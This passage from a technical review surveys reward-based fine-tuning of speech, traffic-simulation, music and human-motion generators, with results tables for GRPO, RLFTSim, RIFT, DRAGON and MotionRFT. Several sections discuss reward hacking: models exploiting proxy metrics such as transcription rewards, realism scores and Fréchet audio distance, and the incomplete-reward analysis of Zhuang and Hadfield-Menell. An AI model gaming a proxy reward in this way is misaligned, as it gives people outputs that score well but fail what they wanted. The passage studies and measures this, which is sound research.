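| EmphTTS | 0.75 | 3.25% | – |

GRPO improved emphasis and reduced word errors, and the slowed-down version shows that longer recordings alone don't explain the gain. In a separate test of how human the speech sounded, scores were almost identical before and after GRPO. However, listeners had no significant preference between EmphTTS and the simplest alternative.

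A higher score from the detector may also partly reflect exaggerated stress, since it gave the reference recordings, whose emphasis people had checked, an F1 of only 0.60. Qwen3-TTS scored 0.63, yet listeners liked its emphasis about as much as that of EmphTTS. Li and colleagues suggest that the better overall sound of Qwen3-TTS influenced the listeners' choices.

They present the emphasis reward as a way to avoid the monotony that Shin and colleagues found, but they don't measure pitch variation or diversity. Their design also makes collapse less likely regardless of the reward, because training can change only one number per recording.

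### Why intonation goes first

A speech recogniser should produce the same transcript whether a sentence sounds bored or delighted, so a reward based on that transcript does not penalise a generator for getting the intonation wrong.

The recogniser probably gives plain speech slightly better scores. In the tests by Xiang and colleagues, their system had a lower error rate than human recordings in both Chinese (0.84% against 1.26%) and English (1.54% against 2.14%). Once the error rate is below the human rate, further reductions may come from making speech easier to transcribe than human speech. Xiang and colleagues report that lowering the error rate consistently made speech less natural and expressive, so they stopped short of the lowest rate. Gao and colleagues at Alibaba similarly note that speech models tend to speak more slowly when trained with a recognition reward.

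GRPO can amplify a slight preference because it divides rewards by their spread within each group. Even without any preference, training can concentrate the model's output on a few of the many intonations that fit a sentence.

Systems that render the voice with a separate network preserve it better. In the Alibaba experiments, GRPO on a recognition reward cut the Chinese error rate from 4.28% to 3.71%, while speaker similarity fell only from 77.6 to 77.3. Training changed the language model but not the network that renders the voice.

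### Whether the list of rewards can end

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses a general version of this problem, in which people care about several qualities that compete for limited resources, but the reward covers only some of them. If optimisation converges, every quality outside the reward falls to its minimum, because reducing it always frees resources for the rewarded qualities.

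Suppose speech is scored on four qualities: words, voice, pace and intonation. No score can be negative, the squares of the scores can add up to at most 100, and people value the sum of the scores. The source model scores 4 on each quality, for a total of 16.

| Qualities rewarded | Final value of each rewarded quality | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 3 | 5.8 | 17.3 |
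| 4 | 5.0 | 20.0 |

With three rewards, the fourth quality still falls to zero, but people are better off than before training. So the list of rewards can be left incomplete if the remaining losses are tolerable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under conditions such as diminishing returns, any incomplete reward eventually makes people worse off if a neglected quality can become bad enough. Real training stops well before this limit, but it can still go far enough to make speech monotonous.

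Speech developers already use many rewards. Xiang and colleagues first reward the language model for content, duration, diversity and prosody, with a KL penalty. They leave emotional instructions and dialects out of this phase because its rewards don't measure them, and later add a reward for the right dialect. They then train the acoustic network for speaker similarity, intelligibility and audio quality.

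Each new reward is also a proxy that a model may exploit. The Alibaba team rewarded differences between samples and variation in pitch, but a model could earn that reward with random pitch changes as well as expressive ones. Adding this reward raised the Chinese error rate from 3.33% to 3.41%, though the team reports that listeners liked the result best. The diversity measure from Yang and colleagues agrees fairly well with listeners' judgments, but it rose by 27% for one system when they changed only the speed of its recordings.

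Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two ways to avoid naming every quality in the reward: holding everything outside the reward constant, or revising the reward as training proceeds. A KL penalty does the first only roughly, because it penalizes all changes alike. Shin and colleagues' preference rounds are close to the second, because listeners can reject a new fault that nobody predicted. But each round needs new judgements, and the drop in Elo after the second round suggests that more rounds don't always help.

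## Rewarding realism alongside control in traffic, music and motion

Adding a reward for each quality requires naming every quality in advance. A realism reward instead scores an output's overall resemblance to real recordings. Because it compares outputs with recordings, whereas a KL penalty compares them with the source model, it can also correct the source model's faults. Researchers have tried this with simulated traffic, music and human movement.

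### The Waymo realism score

Developers test self-driving cars among simulated road users. Sometimes they need one of those road users to do something specific, such as turn left across the test car's path. *RLFTSim* (Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues, 2026) starts from SMART, a model that selects each road user's next half-second of movement from a fixed vocabulary, much as a language model selects a token. SMART was trained on traffic recordings published by Waymo, a company that runs driverless taxis. Given the first 1.1 seconds of a scene, it simulates the next 8 seconds.

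Waymo's benchmark scores a simulator on 32 different continuations of a scene, called rollouts. It measures features such as speed, acceleration, distance to other road users, collisions and distance to the edge of the road. For each feature and road user, it sorts the simulated values into 20 bins and records the share P in each bin. It then looks up the bin that contains the real value at each moment and takes the geometric mean of those shares:

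score for one feature = [ product over road users and moments of P(bin of the real value) ]^(1/n)

Here n is the number of factors in the product. The realism score is a weighted average of the feature scores.

Suppose a real car spends half its time in one speed bin and half in another. If the simulated car does the same, the score is √(0.5 · 0.5) = 0.5. If the simulated car spends 90% of its time in one bin and 10% in the other, the score is √(0.9 · 0.1) = 0.3. For one car, the logarithm of the score is −H(real) − KL(real ‖ simulated), where H(real) is the entropy of the real car's speed bins, so even a perfect match usually scores below 1. Real recordings scored against themselves get 0.829.

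### A reward for each rollout

The benchmark gives a whole group of rollouts one score, but a policy gradient needs to know which rollouts to make more likely. Ahmadi and colleagues compute this by removing each rollout in turn:

reward for rollout i = average of all the leave-one-out scores − score without rollout i

Suppose four rollouts have leave-one-out scores of 0.76, 0.78, 0.78 and 0.80. Subtracting each score from their average, 0.78, gives rewards of +0.02, 0, 0 and −0.02. The first rollout earns a positive reward because the group is less realistic without it. If only one rollout shows the car driving on, as the real car did, that rollout earns a large reward.

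On average, following this reward raises the expected realism of a group one rollout smaller than the group used in training. Training used groups of four, so it optimised the realism of groups of three, but the benchmark uses 32 rollouts.

Ahmadi and colleagues prove that the variance of this reward falls with the square of the group size, while the variance stays roughly constant if each rollout is scored alone. Much of this fall occurs because a single rollout has less influence on a larger group, which shrinks the useful signal along with the noise. The measured advantage was small. On the full validation set, realism rose from 0.7804 to 0.7830 with the leave-one-out reward and to 0.7821 when rollouts were scored alone.

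A KL penalty held the model near its reference. The penalty's coefficient was adjusted automatically to keep the divergence near 0.01 nats, and the reference moved slowly towards the current model. The next table compares rewards on a fifth of the validation scenes. Its last two columns give the distance from the recorded path, averaged over all rollouts and for the closest rollout.

| Reward | Realism | Collisions | Off-road | Average distance | Closest rollout |
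|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (source model) | 0.7769 | 5.67% | 15.14% | 2.59 m | 1.30 m |
| Realism | 0.7818 | 4.53% | 14.71% | 2.55 m | 1.31 m |
| No collisions or off-road driving | 0.7769 | 4.51% | 13.95% | 2.62 m | 1.36 m |
| Same, plus distance from the recorded path | 0.7788 | 4.93% | 14.73% | 2.39 m | 1.32 m |

The realism reward prevented nearly as many collisions as the safety reward, which targets collisions directly. The safety reward did not improve realism, and it slightly reduced realism on the full validation set.

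The rollouts may have lost some variety. With the realism reward, they were closer to the recorded path on average, but the closest one was slightly farther from it, which would happen if the rollouts became more alike. The pattern is stronger when the reward includes distance from the recorded path.

The realism score can itself favour simulators that produce less varied behaviour. Suppose the real car waits throughout in 60% of scenes of a certain kind and drives on in the other 40%. A simulator that matches these proportions gets an average speed score of 0.6 · 0.6 + 0.4 · 0.4 = 0.52, but one in which the car always waits gets 0.60. This advantage weakens when the score covers many road users or changing behaviour, because a neglected outcome then lowers the whole product.

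### The cost of adding a goal

To add control, Ahmadi and colleagues trained the realism-tuned model further on a mixed reward:

reward = (1 − λ) · realism reward + λ · share of road users that reach their goals

They used λ = 0.1, which gives the realism reward a weight of 0.9 and the goal reward a weight of 0.1. The two rewards have different scales, so realism is not nine times as important. In a scene with nine scored road users, one more reaching its goal adds 0.1/9, or 0.011. In the four-rollout example, the best rollout's realism reward contributes 0.9 · 0.02, or 0.018.

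They compared two ways of giving the model a goal, either appending the goal's coordinates to the road user's state or adding a yes/no flag to the piece of road nearest the goal. They also compared a soft goal, which requires passing within 2 metres of the point at any time, with a hard goal, which requires finishing there. Because road users often miss their goals, training also treats the end positions from the most realistic rollout as the goals, which gives the model successful examples to learn from.

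The test goals were the real road users' final positions. The last column is the loss of realism divided by the fall in the miss rate, both relative to the goal-free model.

| Goal input | Goal type | Miss rate | Realism | Realism lost per point of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 16.63% | 0.7830 | – |
| Coordinates | Soft | 10.47% | 0.7776 | 0.00088 |
| Coordinates | Hard | 14.98% | 0.7774 | 0.00339 |
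| Flag | Soft | 9.18% | 0.7819 | 0.00015 |
| Flag | Hard | 13.39% | 0.7827 | 0.00009 |

With a soft goal, the flag gave more control than the coordinates and lost about a sixth as much realism per point of control. The standard error is about 0.0003 for each realism score and about 0.0005 for a difference between two models. The loss of 0.0054 with coordinates is more than ten times the standard error of a difference. The loss of 0.0011 with a flag and soft goal is a little over twice that standard error, and the loss of 0.0003 with a hard goal could easily be chance. A scene-by-scene paired comparison would be more sensitive, but Ahmadi and colleagues report one only for the goal-free rewards.

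The earlier realism training had gained 0.0026. The model with the flag and soft goal kept over half of that gain, while both models with coordinates ended below the original source model.

Adding coordinates as an input seems to cause most of the loss of realism in the two models that use them. Both lost almost the same amount, although one gained nearly four times as much control. Ahmadi and colleagues expect coordinates to need more training than a flag, which has only two values, because coordinates are continuous and enlarge the model's input.

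The ranking reverses for unusual goals. In 100 scenes, the researchers chose a manoeuvre the real driver had not made, such as a U-turn or lane change.

| Model | Passed the goal | Finished at the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Source model | 42.9% | 35.4% |
| Coordinates, soft goal | 75.3% | 37.6% |
| Coordinates, hard goal | 68.4% | 50.0% |
| Flag, soft goal | 64.5% | 38.8% |
| Flag, hard goal | 50.7% | 44.2% |

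With a soft goal, the model with coordinates now passes the goal 11 points more often than the one with the flag, although this difference is quite uncertain with only 100 scenes. The flag's small disadvantage in the main test may therefore hold mainly for goals that resemble what drivers usually do. Ahmadi and colleagues give no realism score for these scenes. The Waymo score requires a recording for comparison, and there is none of the driver making the other turn.

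### Freezing the part that produces realistic paths

*RIFT* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) protects realism mainly by freezing the part of its driving model that proposes paths. The source model, Pluto, learned from real driving. It proposes many possible paths for each car, scores them and selects the best. *RIFT* trains only the part that scores the paths. This training can change which path a car follows, but every option still comes from the model that learned from real drivers.

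Training takes place in CARLA, a simulator with detailed vehicle physics, and applies GRPO to all the proposed paths as one group. It omits the KL penalty, which would hold the model to the source's preferences even where the user wants something else. For stability, it adds a cap to the usual clipping rule. If an update makes a below-average path five times as probable, ordinary clipping multiplies the path's negative advantage by five, and the cap limits that multiplier to a constant.

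Average route progress rose from 564 for Pluto to 995, and collisions per kilometre changed from 5.1 to 6.8, well within the variation between runs. With a KL penalty in place of the cap, progress was 893 and collisions were 7.2. Those differences are also too small to settle which anchor is better. These are the results when the researchers changed one part of the method at a time:

| Version | Route progress | Collisions per km | Difference from target speed |
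|---|---|---|---|
| RIFT | 995 | 6.83 | 4.46 |
| More aggressive reward | 1,054 | 8.41 | 3.89 |
| Training the path proposals too | 827 | 7.84 | 4.70 |
| Ordinary clipping | 655 | 2.03 | 5.92 |

Chen and colleagues measure realism with the last column, where lower values count as more realistic. By this measure, the aggressive driver is the most realistic of the four, although it also crashes most often. Their other measure tests how closely speeds and accelerations follow a bell curve, but real city speeds needn't follow one, since cars are stopped or moving at normal speed much of the time. Neither measure compares the simulation with real traffic, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that realism is still difficult to measure. The results support their claims about progress better than their claims about realism.

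### Fréchet audio distance as a reward

Music has no equivalent of a recorded path to follow, so *DRAGON* (Bai, Casebeer and colleagues, 2025) rewards closeness to a whole collection of real music. It starts from a diffusion model that turns a text prompt into 32 seconds of instrumental music. The reward is based on the Fréchet audio distance, the audio counterpart of FID.

The distance has two versions. The per-song version cuts one song into short pieces, computes features for each piece and compares the features' mean and covariance with those of the reference collection. This gives every song its own score. The whole-set version compares a batch of songs with the collection, so like the Waymo score, it doesn't show which individual samples helped.

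Bai and colleagues solve this by swapping songs between two batches that the model generates from the same prompts. The batch with the lower distance starts as the good set. For each prompt in turn, the algorithm swaps the two songs and keeps the swap only if it lowers the good set's distance. For example, if the distance starts at 8.2, the algorithm keeps a first swap that lowers it to 8.1 and reverses a second that raises it to 8.3. Training then uses a relative of DPO to make the good set more likely and the other set less likely, measuring both changes against the source model.

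The features came from the VAE, which is the network that compresses audio for the generator, and from CLAP, a network that relates sounds to text as CLIP does for pictures. The table shows how often each trained model beat the source model, so 50% means no difference. A separate network, trained on 2,301 human ratings of generated music, predicted the aesthetics score.

| Distance used as the reward | Same distance | Distance with the other network | Predicted aesthetics | Match with the prompt |
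|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per song, VAE | 93.9% | 83.9% | 78.3% | 50.9% |
| Per song, CLAP | 73.6% | 49.5% | 61.5% | 51.6% |
| Whole set, VAE | 70.5% | 1.0% | 51.4% | 49.7% |
| Whole set, CLAP | 73.6% | 61.5% | 58.3% | 45.7% |

The per-song VAE reward improved every measure of quality and left the match with the prompt almost unchanged. The whole-set VAE reward improved the distance it was based on, but when measured with CLAP features, the source model was closer to the real music in 99% of comparisons. This rate indicates a consistent direction but not the size of the change, because all the comparisons reuse the same generated songs.

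Diversity, measured by the Vendi score, fell by an average of 17.7% under per-song rewards and 3.2% under whole-set rewards. The formula may explain the difference. If half of the reference music is quiet and half is loud, a set can match it with some quiet songs and some loud ones, but a single song must contain both kinds of passage, which makes songs more alike.

CLAP places text and sound in the same feature space, so the reference can also be a set of captions. Rewarding each song for closeness to the captions of real music gave a 78.3% win rate on predicted aesthetics and 65.4% on match with the prompt. Fidelity and control both improved, at least by these automatic measures, which both rely on CLAP.

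Listeners preferred the trained models' music, but by less than the aesthetics score predicted. Twenty-one people compared five-second clips from the source model with clips from two trained models. They preferred the model trained on the per-song VAE distance 61.0% of the time (95% confidence interval about 56% to 66%, if the 420 comparisons were independent). They preferred the model trained directly on predicted aesthetics 60.2% of the time, although its win rate on that score was 85.2%. Bai and colleagues attribute this gap partly to overfitting. Five-second clips are also too short to show whether a whole piece is musically coherent.

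### Matching the words and the movement

Text-to-motion models turn a description, such as "a person marches like a soldier", into the movement of a human body. *MotionRL* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2024) trained one with three rewards: match with the text, closeness to a recorded motion for the same text, and predicted human preference. It trained only on motions that no other motion in the batch dominated, rather than adding the rewards into one number. One motion dominates another if it is at least as good on every reward and better on at least one. For example, if three motions score (0.9, 0.5), (0.6, 0.8) and (0.5, 0.4) on text match and realism alone, training uses only the first two. A KL penalty kept the model close to the original model.

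| Rewards | Text match | FID | Predicted preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 0.519 | 0.090 | 0.495 |
| Text and realism | 0.528 | 0.064 | 0.465 |
| All three | 0.531 | 0.064 | 0.494 |

Text match here is the share of motions for which a retrieval network ranks the correct description first. The combined model equalled or nearly equalled the best result in every column, much as image models did when trained on both control and preference.

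*MotionRFT* (Tan, Weng and colleagues, 2026) rewards text match and similarity to a recorded motion equally, and gives small weights to predicted preference and to a classifier that tells real motion from generated motion. The similarity reward keeps each motion near the data that the model first learned from. Like DRaFT, the method backpropagates the reward to the model's weights, but it scores the unfinished motion at each denoising step and does not carry the gradient back to earlier steps, which avoids storing the whole sampling process. Scoring unfinished samples suits motion better than images because a partly noisy motion is still fairly easy to interpret.

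They applied the method to several source models. The last column measures how much motions for the same text differ.

| Source model | Text match | Text match of real motion | FID | Variety for one text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLD | 0.504 → 0.593 | 0.511 | 0.450 → 0.101 | 2.27 → 1.64 |
| MLD++ | 0.548 → 0.603 | 0.511 | 0.073 → 0.052 | 1.68 → 1.34 |
| ACMDM | 0.508 → 0.517 | 0.503 | 0.109 → 0.084 | 2.16 → 1.83 |
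| HY-Motion | 0.445 → 0.499 | 0.473 | 1.258 → 0.985 | 1.79 → 1.60 |

Text match and FID improved for all four models, while variety fell by 11% to 28%. Tan and colleagues see the drop as a natural result of following the text more consistently. Some of the lost variety may be motions that didn't fit the text, but the team didn't measure variety separately for motions that did.

The similarity reward could also reduce variety, because it pulls every sample for a text towards one recorded motion, but it doesn't seem to be the main cause. EasyTune, an earlier version of the method, rewarded only agreement with the text and lost about as much variety on MLD, ending at 1.62.

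All four trained models also score higher than real motion on matching their texts. Gains beyond real motion's score may mean that the model has learned the clearest or most typical version of each action, which the retrieval network recognises more easily. They can't mean that the movement is more like what people do when they follow the description.

Tan and colleagues checked for reward hacking with three physical measures that the reward did not include. They used a version of each method that estimates the finished motion at every step, so the scores differ slightly from those above.

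| Motion | Text match | FID | Floating feet | Jitter | Amount of movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real recordings | 0.511 | 0.002 | 0.078 | 0.0219 | 0.0452 |
| MLD | 0.504 | 0.450 | 0.194 | 0.0101 | 0.0341 |
| EasyTune | 0.568 | 0.194 | 0.169 | 0.0127 | 0.0317 |
| MotionRFT | 0.577 | 0.137 | 0.122 | 0.0085 | 0.0357 |

With the full reward, feet float less and bodies move more, and both changes bring the motion closer to the recordings. Jitter is harder to interpret. Tan and colleagues count less jitter as better, but real recordings have more of it than any of the models. They have more than twice as much as MotionRFT, so by this measure the full method makes movement smoother than real movement.

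In the user study, five people judged the motions generated for each of 100 texts on text match, fidelity and smoothness over time. They preferred EasyTune to MLD on all three. This is good evidence that control and the quality of single motions can improve together, but the study used the simpler method, without the added realism rewards.

### When the realism score is also the target

Training a model to raise a realism score makes that score weaker evidence of realism. A higher score may mean that the outputs are more realistic, or that the model has learned to exploit gaps in what the score measures.

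The Waymo score, for example, treats each feature separately. Suppose real drivers slow down near pedestrians. A simulated driver who crawls along empty roads and speeds past pedestrians could spend the same share of time as a real driver at each speed and at each distance from other people, and so score just as well on both features. Time to collision, another feature in the score, would catch some of these cases, but the score would still miss other combinations. Ahmadi and colleagues acknowledge that the score is a proxy, and that flaws in it may explain why it levels off.

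A fall in a rewarded score is more informative than a rise. The models with coordinate inputs lost realism even though their reward included it, so the choice of reward is unlikely to explain the loss. The comparison between coordinates and flags is also fairly reliable, because all four models had the same realism reward and the same opportunity to exploit it.

Researchers can leave one measure out of the reward and use it as an independent test. For traffic, they could train without time to collision and check whether it still improves. In the music experiments, CLAP's distance was an independent test of the model trained on the whole-set VAE distance, and it led to the opposite conclusion from the reward. Neither network can show which conclusion is right. Listeners could, but Bai and colleagues did not include that model in their listening test.
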